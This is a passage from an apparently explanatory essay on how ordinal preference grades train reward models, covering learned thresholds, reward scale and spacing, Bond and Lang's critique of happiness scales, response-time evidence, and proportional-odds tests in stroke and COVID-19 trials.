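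Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. If a coarse label is a fine label with extra randomness added, the complexity is no higher with the fine label than with the coarse one. By this measure, any scale that meets the condition is at least as good as a choice between two options. The theorem concerns an upper bound on the error for new pairs, so it does not guarantee a better model in every case.

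The condition is doubtful, because how much better a response is differs from how many people prefer it. Suppose that two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake. Almost everyone would prefer the correct one, but only slightly. If "slightly better" has the label 0.75, the average label is about 0.75, but the true share of people who prefer the correct response is close to 1. Liu and colleagues propose changing the instructions so that annotators choose "slightly better" when they think 75% of people would prefer the response. That would make the labels meaningful, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions. The HelpSteer3 instructions instead define the strengths by differences in helpfulness.

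The top label can also cause problems. If "much better" has a label of 0.95, no mixture of labels can average 0.99, so the condition fails for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

#### Finer grades and ties in practice

To test finer grades, Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that one response was better than the other in each of 77,016 pairs. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from each probability and trained two small language models as reward models, five times each. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

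| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding a middle option. On held-out pairs from the training collection, accuracy was between 93% and 94% with every kind of label. The researchers generated the labels to meet the theorem's condition instead of collecting grades from people, so the results support the theorem but provide no evidence that human grades meet its condition.

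A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Adding ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. Gemma scored 83.2% without ties, 84.9% with 25% ties and 82.4% with 75% ties, while Llama scored 76.6%, 76.7% and 77.5% at the same shares. When all pairs were ties, however, the models learned nothing, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

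Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Without ties, Gemma ranked 94% of the held-out pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy against the larger model's probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60. The sampling procedure probably explains this. It labels each pair either as a tie or as a win for the response that the larger model ranks higher, so once ties are removed, the labels never contradict the larger model's ranking and nothing limits how far apart training pushes the rewards.

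### Why perfectly ordered data drive rewards to infinity

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with learned thresholds. They apply the ordered logit to the reward gap and learn the thresholds and the reward model together, using either the likelihood or the all-threshold loss. If every training pair has a gap inside the interval for its grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss.

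For example, if a pair is graded "slightly better", the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5, and the reward gap is 1, the model gives the observed grade a probability of 0.245. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises the probability to 0.462, and multiplying them by 10 instead raises it to 0.987. The loss keeps falling toward zero as the scale grows but never reaches it, so no finite values minimize the loss.

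A pair whose gap lies in the wrong interval counteracts this, because its loss grows roughly in proportion to the multiplier. Annotators contradict one another, but the HelpSteer data contain only one averaged grade per pair, and a large network can fit most of these grades. On HelpSteer3, the model predicted about 85% of the training grades exactly. In a run where nothing limited the thresholds, they grew throughout training.

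To stop the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared thresholds. This keeps the best solution finite for the middle grades, whose intervals have two ends. The interval for "much better" has no upper end, so with the thresholds fixed, a wider gap still lowers the loss for every pair with that grade. On perfectly ordered data, a sufficiently flexible model would therefore still have no finite best solution, although they say that the penalty ensures one. The effect is weak, however. At a gap 5 units above the top threshold, the slope of the loss is only 0.007 in magnitude, and in the experiments with the penalty the rewards settled at moderate values.

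The thresholds settled early in training when the penalty constant was 1, but jumped between plateaus when it was 0.1. The researchers discarded models saved during the jumps because those models gave unreliable rewards. The stronger penalty also gave slightly smaller rewards, so the penalty's strength partly determines the unit of the rewards.

### Symmetric thresholds and benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues try two versions of the likelihood. The symmetric version requires the six thresholds to form mirror-image pairs, so it learns only three numbers, while the asymmetric version learns all six separately. They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the probabilities of the grades.

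They motivate the asymmetric version with psychological biases, such as that annotators might be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. But "response 1 is much better" and "response 2 is much worse" are the same grade on this scale, so separate thresholds can capture only an effect of the order of the responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response slightly more often (41.6% of pairs) than the first (36.5%). Wang and colleagues note that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. If so, the rewards should account for the imbalance and the thresholds should stay symmetric.

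The experiments covered two data sets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, which makes 12 settings. Averaging the published results over the six settings for each benchmark gives this table:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
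| Likelihood, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold, asymmetric | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric likelihood is the best choice overall, but older losses scored highest in four settings. On RewardBench, the scaled loss was best for the model Mistral with both data sets, beating the all-threshold loss by 1.7 points on HelpSteer2 and the symmetric likelihood by 0.7 on HelpSteer3. The soft-label loss was best on RewardBench for Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, beating the symmetric likelihood by 3.9 points. On RM-Bench, the margin loss was best for Mistral trained on HelpSteer3, beating the asymmetric likelihood by 1.2 points.

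Afsharrad and colleagues report an average advantage of 2% to 5% for the symmetric version. It beat the strongest older loss on each benchmark, by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. The other two threshold versions did no better than the margin loss on either benchmark, so learning thresholds is not enough to beat the older losses. The researchers used one random seed, and small differences may therefore be due to chance.

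The labels also limit what can be concluded from these results. HelpSteer's grades are rounded averages, and averaging treats the steps between grades as equal, so the labels already contained that assumption before the ordered model was trained on them.

### Does the new loss make smaller errors?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the symmetric likelihood with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, using the same language model and HelpSteer2 data for both. When a reward model ranks a RewardBench pair wrongly, the error margin is the amount by which the worse response's reward exceeds the better one's. The symmetric likelihood reduced the average error margin by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501, and the largest from about 20 to about 2.5. They conclude that the model trained with the symmetric likelihood makes mistakes only when it is unsure.

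These figures depend on the size of the rewards. Dividing every Bradley–Terry reward by 7.6 would match the new model's average error margin without changing any ranking. The new model's rewards are likely to be smaller because it has a penalty that limits them, which the ordinary loss lacks.

The ratio of the average error margin to the largest does not depend on the unit. It is 0.19 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.20 for the new one, so the two sets of errors are spread out in much the same way. The ratio is crude because it depends on the single worst error in each set. It would be better to divide the error margins by the typical gap on correctly ranked pairs, or to rescale each model's rewards on held-out pairs and then compare its predicted probabilities with the actual results. The paper gives no figures for either.

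The smaller margins matter to a developer who reads the rewards as log-odds. A gap of 3.8 implies 98% confidence in a wrong answer, while a gap of 0.5 implies 62%. But dividing the rewards by a constant would correct this, and a developer who tunes β in policy training makes the same correction. The fall in errors from 433 to 282 is better evidence for the new loss because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

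### Fitting thresholds afterwards

A developer could also train a reward model with an older loss and add thresholds afterwards. To test this, Afsharrad and colleagues froze three such models, fitted six thresholds to the reward gaps on the HelpSteer2 training pairs, and predicted the grades of 448 held-out pairs.

A rule that ignores the responses and always answers "equal" provides a baseline for the results. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of grades are 0 and 33% are "slightly better" in either direction. The standard deviation of 1.72 then implies that about 28% are "better" and 17% "much better". Always answering "equal" would be wrong by 0.33 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.17 × 3 = 1.40 grades on average.

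| Method | Average error in grades | Exact | Within one grade | Within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "equal" (estimated) | 1.40 | 22% | 55% | 83% |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Symmetric likelihood, fitted together | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

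All three later-fitted models did worse than the constant answer on every measure, while the jointly trained model did better, with an average error about a quarter lower than the constant answer's. Its large advantage over the other three models is therefore mostly due to their badly fitted thresholds.

This probably happened because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same pairs that had trained the reward models. A network can produce large, clean gaps on its training pairs but much less reliable gaps on new ones. The margin model's average error was 0.99 on the training pairs, less than half its error on the held-out pairs. The procedure also fitted no multiplier for the gaps, so it could adjust the thresholds but could not scale down the gaps to account for noise. With a multiplier and separate data for the fit, a useless reward model would get a multiplier of zero and do about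 as well as the best constant answer.

Another puzzle is that the description of the procedure defines each gap as the winner's reward minus the loser's, but pairs it with a grade that is negative whenever the first response wins. If the researchers had done this, they could not have used the thresholds to determine which response won. The margin model came within two grades on 95.7% of training pairs, which would be impossible without that information, so the definition is probably a misprint. Later fitting has not yet been fairly tested.

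### Two figures for exact grades

The paper also reports that the symmetric model predicts about 55% of grades exactly and 85% within one grade, much better than the 29.7% and 72.5% in the table. According to the appendices, the first two figures come from HelpSteer3 validation data and the table's figures from held-out HelpSteer2 data. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs, the model predicted 60.2% of grades exactly, about twice its rate on the held-out pairs.

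HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, which should improve accuracy. Its grades are also distributed differently. Wang and colleagues report that most of its subsets have peaks near "better" in each direction, whereas HelpSteer2 has a single peak at 0. With two such peaks, a model that picks the right winner and always predicts "better" will often be exactly right. Comparing exact accuracy across the two data sets therefore requires a simple baseline for each, and neither accuracy figure measures how well the model would predict grades on a third data set.

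### Tests with wrong labels

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 training grades to test how robust the symmetric model is to errors. They moved grades up or down one step at random in one test and replaced grades with random ones in the other.

| Share of grades changed | RewardBench, moved one step | RewardBench, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
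| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every grade by one step did no visible harm. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds with absorbing systematic bias, but the test contained none, because grades moved in both directions equally often. A simpler explanation is that one step cannot turn a preference for one response into a preference for the other. "Slightly better" can only become "better" or "equal". Only pairs that started as "equal" gain a false winner. Any loss that learns from the direction of preference might do as well, but the researchers did not run the older losses on the corrupted grades.

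A better test of the thresholds would exaggerate every preference by one step, as an annotator who tends to overstate preferences might. The scores with moved grades range from 80.8 to 84.6 with no steady trend, which suggests how much scores vary by chance. This 3.8-point spread is about twice the symmetric likelihood's average lead over the scaled loss on the same benchmark.

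## What fixes the spacing of the learned reward

Policy training uses both the order of the rewards and the sizes of the gaps between them, but grades alone contain very little information about those sizes. A reward model learns them by combining the grades with an assumption about something unobserved, usually the noise in people's judgements.

### Grades without noise

The simplest case is a person who never makes a mistake. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) study this case in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, using simulated robots that learn from graded clips. Their method, Ranked Return Regression, takes one clip from each grade and adds up the model's rewards over each clip to get its return. It then ranks the clips by return, from 0 for the worst, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and grade. For example, if clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 get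 ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Because ranks change in jumps, the method uses a smooth approximation of them.

The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The person has a fixed reward function, and each grade covers its own range of returns, without errors.
2. The reward model can represent that function.
3. The smooth ranks equal the true ranks.

According to the theorem, the loss is then lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every clip a higher return than any clip with a lower grade. Kharyal and colleagues call this set complete, because it includes every reward function that fits the grades, and minimal, because it includes none that contradicts them. No other loss could narrow the set without a further assumption.

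A second theorem applies when each smooth rank is wrong by at most a small amount ε, and it covers any reward function with a loss of at most ε². If the model orders n clips wrongly, at least two are out of place by at least one rank, so the loss is at least 2(1 − ε)²/n. The loss separates right orders from wrong ones as long as this bound exceeds ε², which limits ε to 0.45 with three grades and 0.39 with five.

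These theorems show that noise-free grades determine only the order of rewards for responses with different grades. For a bad, a neutral and a good response, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are a solution, and so are 0, 1 and 100. Two responses with the same grade can come in either order. Once the order of the grades is right, the loss is zero and training stops changing the rewards, so the final gaps between them depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.

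Grades in robot tasks carry a little more information about the spacing because a clip's return is a sum of rewards. If a clip with two small steps forward gets a better grade than a clip with one large step and a pause, then, ignoring discounting, twice the reward for a small step must exceed the reward for a large step plus the reward for standing still. Many clips together can narrow down the gaps between rewards considerably. A language model usually gets one reward for a whole response, so the order of the grades does not restrict the gaps in this way.

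Kharyal and colleagues first compared their loss with that of White and colleagues on three tasks, using a fixed set of clips graded by a program. Robots trained with the new loss learned significantly faster or reached higher returns on every task. The researchers then tested their method against four others, including three that learn from comparisons, on six further tasks where grading continued during training. It learned faster than all the others on three tasks and finished with higher returns on four. It also had its own schedule for requesting grades and its own way of choosing clips, but removing these made little difference on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

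Eight people then graded 100 clips for one or both of two tasks and chose how many grades to use (between 4 and 12). Robots trained on these grades again did better with the new loss, and almost as well as robots trained on program-generated grades. The participants often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns, so the assumption of error-free grading failed, at least if they were judging the true return. When grades conflict, no reward function brings the loss to zero, and the strength of the smoothing probably helps set the gaps.

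White and colleagues' loss fixes the spacing because it ties returns to the boundaries between grades. Kharyal and colleagues object that the loss pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's interval. This is roughly right for the middle grades, but the gradient always pushes returns up for the top grade and down for the bottom grade. The boundaries depend on the mix of clips, so the spacing does too.

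### How noise creates gaps

Suppose a form has two grades, "good" and "bad". Half of all people call response X good, 80% call Y good and 99% call Z good. A threshold model turns these shares into scores, but the scores depend on the distribution of the noise:

| Assumed noise | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Gap from Y to Z, divided by gap from X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
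| Normal | 0 | 0.84 | 2.33 | 1.8 |
| Logistic | 0 | 1.39 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 1.38 | 31.82 | 22.1 |

All four models reproduce the shares exactly. But with uniform noise, the reward gap between Y and Z is smaller than the gap between X and Y, while with Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, it is 22 times as large. The last column does not depend on the units, so tuning β would not remove this disagreement.

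A form with more grades allows a partial check, because the same noise has to explain the shares above every threshold. A good fit shows that there is a scale on which people's impressions are equally spread out around every response, but not that equal steps on this scale are equally valuable. If we replace every impression and every threshold by its exponential, each impression still lies between the same two thresholds, so every person gives every response the same grade as before. Grades therefore can't determine which of the two scales is right for averaging.

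### Bond and Lang's argument

This ambiguity is the basis of a well-known attack on happiness research. Economists often compare the average happiness of two groups, using surveys with answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that such comparisons are almost never valid without strong extra assumptions. Their argument has these steps:

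1. Happiness is continuous, and each answer covers an interval of it.
2. Everyone uses the same thresholds. (Bond and Lang doubt this but grant it for the sake of the argument.)
3. An answer reveals only the interval, so any monotone transformation of happiness and the thresholds fits the data equally well.
4. One group has the higher average under every such transformation only if, at every level of happiness, at least as large a share of that group lies above it. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.
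5. If the two distributions have the same unbounded shape, such as the normal curve, but different spreads, neither group dominates the other.
6. Two estimated spreads are practically never equal, and even equal estimates would not prove that the true spreads are equal.

Some transformation therefore reverses the ranking of the averages. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in the second. The first group is happier on average, but the two cumulative distributions cross at 1, which is above 69% of the people in each group. At every level beyond 1, a larger share of the second group than of the first lies above that level. For instance, 6.7% of the second group lies above 3, compared with 0.6% of the first.

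Taking the exponential of everyone's happiness, h, reverses the ranking. When h is normal, the average of exp(h) is exp(mean + variance/2), which is exp(0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 2.7 for the first group and exp(0 + 2) ≈ 7.4 for the second. A milder transformation, exp(ch), is enough for any c above 1/3. If the happier group had the wider spread instead, −exp(−ch) would reverse the ranking for a large enough c, because it stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

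Bond and Lang also show that a model with a separate spread for each group can rank two groups in the wrong order even without a transformation. In one example, 55% of both groups are "not too happy". In the first group, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy", compared with 30% and 15% in the second. The first group's answers are clearly better, yet with normal distributions and thresholds at 0 and 1, its estimated mean is −0.18, below the second group's −0.14. The extra "very happy" answers imply a wider spread, and because most people are below the lower threshold, a wider spread lowers the estimated mean. A reward model that predicts both a score and a noise width for each response could likewise lower a response's score when some of its middling grades become top grades.

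### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known findings in an empirical appendix with the same title. They assumed normal distributions, then looked for an exponential transformation that would change the conclusion. To judge how extreme each transformation was, they compared the resulting distribution of happiness with the skewed distributions of income and wealth in the United States.

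| Finding under normal distributions | What changes it |
|---|---|
| American happiness falls slightly as national income rises | Stretching the bottom, with far less skew than income, makes the relation positive |
| Happiness is U-shaped over the life cycle in most of the European countries studied | The shape changes in several countries. In Denmark, happiness rises with age if the top is stretched and falls if the bottom is |
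| A point of unemployment costs 1.7 times as much happiness as a point of inflation | Mild stretching of the top makes the costs equal |
| Countries can be ranked by average happiness | Nigeria comes first if the top is stretched and last if the bottom is |
| A programme that helped poor families move to better-off areas made them happier | Stretching the top, with less skew than income, reverses it |
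| Married people are happier than people who never married | Mild stretching of the top reverses it for men. For women, only extreme stretching of the bottom does |
| Married people with children at home are less happy than those without | Stretching the bottom, with about as much skew as wealth, reverses it |
| American women have become less happy relative to men | Mild stretching of the bottom makes the trend insignificant, but reversing it takes far more |
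| Disabled people are less happy | Only stretching the top, with much more skew than wealth, reverses it |

Bond and Lang conclude that transformations with no more skew than wealth can reverse or eliminate nearly all the findings. The exceptions are the findings on disability and on marriage for women, and Bond and Lang warn that another kind of transformation might reverse even these more easily. They rejected the assumption of equal spreads wherever they could test it. Unequal thresholds are a separate problem, and they also rejected the assumption of equal thresholds wherever the survey had enough answers for a test.

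Transforming the happiness scale changes the estimated effect of unemployment. Unemployment looks worse when the bottom of the scale is stretched, because this gives more weight to the least happy people, who are more likely to have lost their jobs. Stretching the top gives more weight to the happiest people, who probably have secure jobs. If happiness is assumed to be as skewed as income, unemployment even appears to raise average happiness slightly, though not significantly. Choosing a scale for happiness or for a reward therefore also means choosing how much the worst outcomes count.

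### How extreme the transformations are

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many of these reversals are possible only in theory. Bond and Lang transform the hidden score instead of relabelling the grades, so they also change the distances between people who gave the same answer. The top and bottom intervals have no outer limit, so transforming the score can remove even a lead at every step of the scale, which no relabelling could reverse.

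Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative because they depend on unobserved movements in the tails. This reply is reasonable for happiness surveys but weaker for AI systems. The lowest grade may cover both useless and dangerous answers, and a developer has good reason to care about the difference.

Their second reply is that people would have to use the scale very unevenly. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, relabelling each grade h as exp(h) makes the step from 9 to 10 about 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Experiments suggest that people use scales much more evenly than that. In one by the economist Bernard van Praag, 361 people gave numbers to five verbal labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average positions were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". These positions give a C of 0.17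 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of non-linearity, almost exactly the average the two later found for life satisfaction. But the step from "bad" to the middle label is still more than twice the step from "very bad" to "bad".

The reply is also less convincing for forms with few grades. Kaiser and Vendrik matched the three happiness answers in one American survey to a ten-point scale in another, and estimated that the upper step was only 0.62 times as large as the lower one. A ratio of about 0.5 would reverse the sign of the relation between national income and happiness, so they accept that a reversal may be plausible, though not a statistically significant one. Reward-model data sets typically have about five grades, which puts them between the two cases.

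Kaiser and Vendrik tested their claims on 557,999 answers from a German panel survey with eleven grades. No relabelling could reverse the harm from unemployment. After allowing for fixed differences between people, they could reverse the effects of income, marriage and disability in some versions of the analysis, but only with steps that grew by a factor of four or more from each grade to the next. The only plausible reversal was for having children, whose effect was close to zero. Bond and Lang's method could reverse every effect, but only with very uneven steps.

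Trade-offs were much less stable, as they were in Kaiser and Lepinteur's later study. With equal steps, an unemployed person would need about €146,000 in extra household income to be as satisfied as someone who was not unemployed. The figure falls to €93,000 if each step is 1.5 times the one below it, and rises to €274,000 if the steps shrink at the same rate. Kaiser and Vendrik consider both scales plausible, but over ten steps the largest becomes 37 times the smallest, and C is 0.34, twice the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured. The realistic range is therefore probably narrower.

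### Comparing medians and other percentiles

Another reply is to compare medians instead of averages. *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) recommends this because a monotone transformation cannot change which of two medians is higher. In the calculation above, the medians are 0.5 and 0 before the transformation and 1.65 and 1 after it, so the first group has the higher median both times, even though its average falls below the second group's. Chen and colleagues point out that all nine findings still hold for medians, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are the same.

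This defence still depends on the shape of the distribution when both medians lie in the same interval. In Bond and Lang's perverse example, 55% of each group chose the lowest answer, so both medians are below the first threshold and we cannot tell from the answers alone which is higher. The normal model ranks them only by extrapolation. Chen and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate medians without assuming a particular distribution, and with it they confirmed that American happiness had not risen with national income.

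For a developer, the bigger difficulty is that a median doesn't reflect how bad the bad outcomes are. In the earlier example, response B ranks higher than response A because its median grade is 4 and A's is 3. B would still rank higher if the 25 people who gave it a 1 had found it dangerous. Similarly, a policy can have an excellent median grade even if it fails disastrously on 40% of prompts.

Comparing more percentiles shows more of how A and B differ, still without assuming a distribution. If people use the same thresholds for both responses, A is better at every percentile from the 2nd to the 35th, and B is better from the 45th to the 93rd. For example, at the 20th percentile A's grade is 3 and B's is 1. At the other percentiles both have the same grade, so the data cannot rank them there. No monotone transformation can change these conclusions, but they do not determine which response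 to choose.

### Response times as extra evidence

Besides grades, a form can record how long people take to answer, as Liu and Netzer (2023) propose in *Happy Times*. Someone who is very happy should choose "happy" faster than someone close to the threshold, so response times can reveal differences between people who gave the same answer.

Their basic model for two possible answers assumes that response time depends only on the distance between a person's happiness and the threshold, and that equal distances on either side take equal time. This supplies some of the missing spacing. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two groups answer "happy", but half of these people answer within two seconds in the first group and only a quarter do in the second. More of the first group must then lie far above the threshold. The first group is happier on every scale if, at every moment, the share that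 has already answered "happy" is at least as large as in the second group and the share that has already answered "unhappy" is no larger.

Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online and asked follow-up questions to test the assumption. People who first chose "rather happy" and later refined this to "very happy" had answered the first question faster than those who later chose "moderately happy". The pattern appeared in all 28 such comparisons, and 25 were significant at the 1% level. But the relation is weak for individuals. In a regression in the online appendix, the follow-up answer explained only about 0.5% of the variation in response times, so it would take many people's times to learn anything about one response.

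When the survey offered two answers, response times were enough to rank the group averages in every comparison on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They were often not enough for patience, and results for overall happiness were mixed. When it offered three answers, the method could not rank any groups. Response times for the middle answer are hard to interpret because a person who moves away from one end of the middle interval gets closer to the other. Liu and Netzer conclude that two answers with response times may be better than a longer list of answers.

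*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to other hidden variables, including quality and strength of preference, which are closer to what reward modeling requires. But annotators who grade a chatbot spend much of their time reading. A long response takes longer to grade even if the decision is easy, so a developer would have to separate reading time from decision time before using grading times in this way.

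### Ranking responses and ranking policies

Picking the best of several responses to a prompt is fairly safe, since it needs only their order. It goes wrong mainly when people disagree much more about one response than another, as with A and B.

Comparing policies is riskier because it requires averaging over good and bad responses. Suppose a steady policy's responses always score 1, while a risky policy's responses usually score 2 but score −3 when it fails. The table shows how often the risky policy can fail before its average reward drops to that of the steady one.

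| Reward | Steady response | Success | Failure | Failure rate at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | −3 | 20% |
| exp(score) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 0.05 | 64% |
| −exp(−score) | −0.37 | −0.14 | −20.09 | 1.2% |

All three rewards rank the responses in the same order and, with matching thresholds, fit the grades equally well. But a policy that fails half the time comes out ahead under one reward, while a policy that fails once in 50 prompts falls behind under another. Multiplying the score by 0.4 before taking the exponential makes the transformations much milder, but the failure rate at which the policies tie still moves to 38% or 7.7%. The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, because training still maximises the average reward minus that penalty.

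The grades also give the least guidance on how low to score rare failures. If everyone gives a response a 1, the likelihood of an ordered logit keeps rising as the score falls, so the grades for that response don't determine how low the score should go. The final score depends on similar responses, limits built into the training, and the assumed tail of the noise. A reward model can thus correctly rank a failure below every acceptable response and still penalize it far too little.

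One way to fix the spacing is to tie the scale to an outcome. Bond and Lang did this in other work, linking children's test scores to their later education and wages. They doubt it would help with happiness, since the result could depend on the outcome chosen, and a researcher who cares about that outcome could measure it directly.

A developer can ask people more directly about the trade-off itself. People could choose between a policy that is always acceptable and one that fails at a stated rate and is otherwise excellent. If they are indifferent when the failure rate is 5%, the drop in value from an acceptable response to a failure must be 19 times the gain from an acceptable response to an excellent one, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between gambles in the same way to give utility an interval scale. The answers would be noisy, and people may find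 such questions harder than grading, but the answers would provide information about the size of the gaps, which ordinary grades don't.

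## Testing whether effects are equal at every threshold

Ordinary grades provide little information about how far apart rewards should be, but we can use them to test the ordered logit's assumption that effects are equal at every threshold. Under this assumption, a change that doubles the odds of a 5 also doubles the odds of exceeding each of the other thresholds. This is clearly false for responses A and B from the earlier example.

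| Grade | Response A | Response B | Log-odds for A minus log-odds for B | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 98% | 75% | +2.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| Above 2 | 90% | 65% | +1.6 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Above 3 | 40% | 55% | −0.6 | −1.2 to −0.04 |
| Above 4 | 7% | 40% | −2.2 | −3.0 to −1.3 |

The ordered logit has to replace these four differences with a single one, and in the earlier fit it put B ahead by about 0.3. The plain average of the four differences puts A ahead by 0.4, so even the sign depends on how a method weights the thresholds. A larger neural network would not help, because it would still output a single score.

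Medical researchers have long experience with this problem because they often grade patients on ordered scales. They call the assumption that effects are equal at every threshold "proportional odds". They usually report odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and call the single estimate for the whole scale the common odds ratio.

### The Brant test and its limits

The Brant test, described in *On testing proportional odds assumptions for proportional odds models* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023), directly compares the coefficients at different thresholds. The analyst splits the scale in two at each threshold, fits an ordinary logistic regression to each split, and measures how much the coefficients differ between regressions relative to their uncertainty. The calculation accounts for every regression using the same grades. For A and B the test statistic is about 59, which is above the 7.8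 cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

The statistic grows in proportion to the number of grades. With 10 people per response instead of 100, roughly the same shares would give a statistic of about 6, and the test would not detect a complete reversal. Liu and colleagues warn that in very large samples even a slight violation can be significant, and that the ordered logit may still be practical. A reward-model data set with 100,000 grades would probably fail the test for almost any feature, so a developer would learn very little from the p-value.

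Clinical trials more often have too few patients. *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes* (Uddin, Bashir and Kahan, 2023) reviewed 16 trials of treatments for COVID-19. Investigators tested the assumption in six of them and never found a violation. Yet in those six trials the common odds ratio was on average 27.5% lower than the odds ratio for survival, compared with 16.8% lower across all 16 trials.

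Some researchers plan to test the assumption first and let the result decide how they analyse the treatment. The *Statistical analysis plan for the randomized controlled trial* of the stroke drug tenecteplase contains such a rule. Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025), in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, explain why it is unnecessary. If a treatment does nothing, both groups have the same distribution of outcomes and every odds ratio is 1, so the assumption holds automatically. The rule can also do harm. In simulated trials of a useless treatment, choosing between the ordered logit and a general chi-squared test in this way raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 8%. (The tenecteplase plan switches to a method much closer to the ordered logit, so the harm there is probably smaller.)

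Long and colleagues recommend describing an effect with a graph of the odds ratio and its confidence interval at each threshold. One number may be a reasonable summary if the estimates all favour the same treatment and the intervals overlap, but neither is true for A and B.

The graph can mislead in small samples too. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, simulated ten trials of 210 patients in which the true odds ratio was 0.3 at every threshold. The estimates ranged from 0.13 to 1.00. In one trial, the estimate was 0.26 at one threshold and 1.00 at two others by chance.

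### Stroke, brain injury and COVID-19

Stroke researchers commonly use the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (dead). Long and colleagues reanalysed MR CLEAN, a trial that compared usual care with endovascular therapy, in which doctors treat a stroke from inside the blocked blood vessel. After 90 days, patients given endovascular therapy had better outcomes across the whole scale, with a common odds ratio of 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.28). The graph showed no substantial departure from that ratio.

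Their second example, RESCUEicp, tested an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure after a brain injury. On a similar scale, the common odds ratio significantly favoured surgery (p = 0.0058). Fewer patients died after surgery, but there was some indication that more were left in a vegetative state or severely disabled, and fewer made a good recovery. Long and colleagues consider the common odds ratio seriously misleading here when reported alone. Like response A, surgery leads to the worst result less often, but also to the best result less often.

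A COVID-19 trial in Brazil shows a reversal in the other direction. Veiga, Prats and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of tocilizumab on clinical outcomes at 15 days*, gave 65 patients the anti-inflammatory drug tocilizumab with standard care and 64 patients standard care alone. They graded patients on a seven-level scale that the World Health Organization developed early in the pandemic, according to the protocol of another trial, *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*. The published counts give these odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that patients did worse on the drug:

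| Status after 15 days | Tocilizumab | Standard care | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited activities or worse | 51% | 59% | 0.71 |
| In hospital or worse | 46% | 52% | 0.81 |
| On oxygen or worse | 37% | 42% | 0.80 |
| On high-flow oxygen, non-invasive ventilation or worse | 28% | 27% | 1.06 |
| On mechanical ventilation or dead | 28% | 20% | 1.50 |
| Dead | 17% | 3% | 6.3 |

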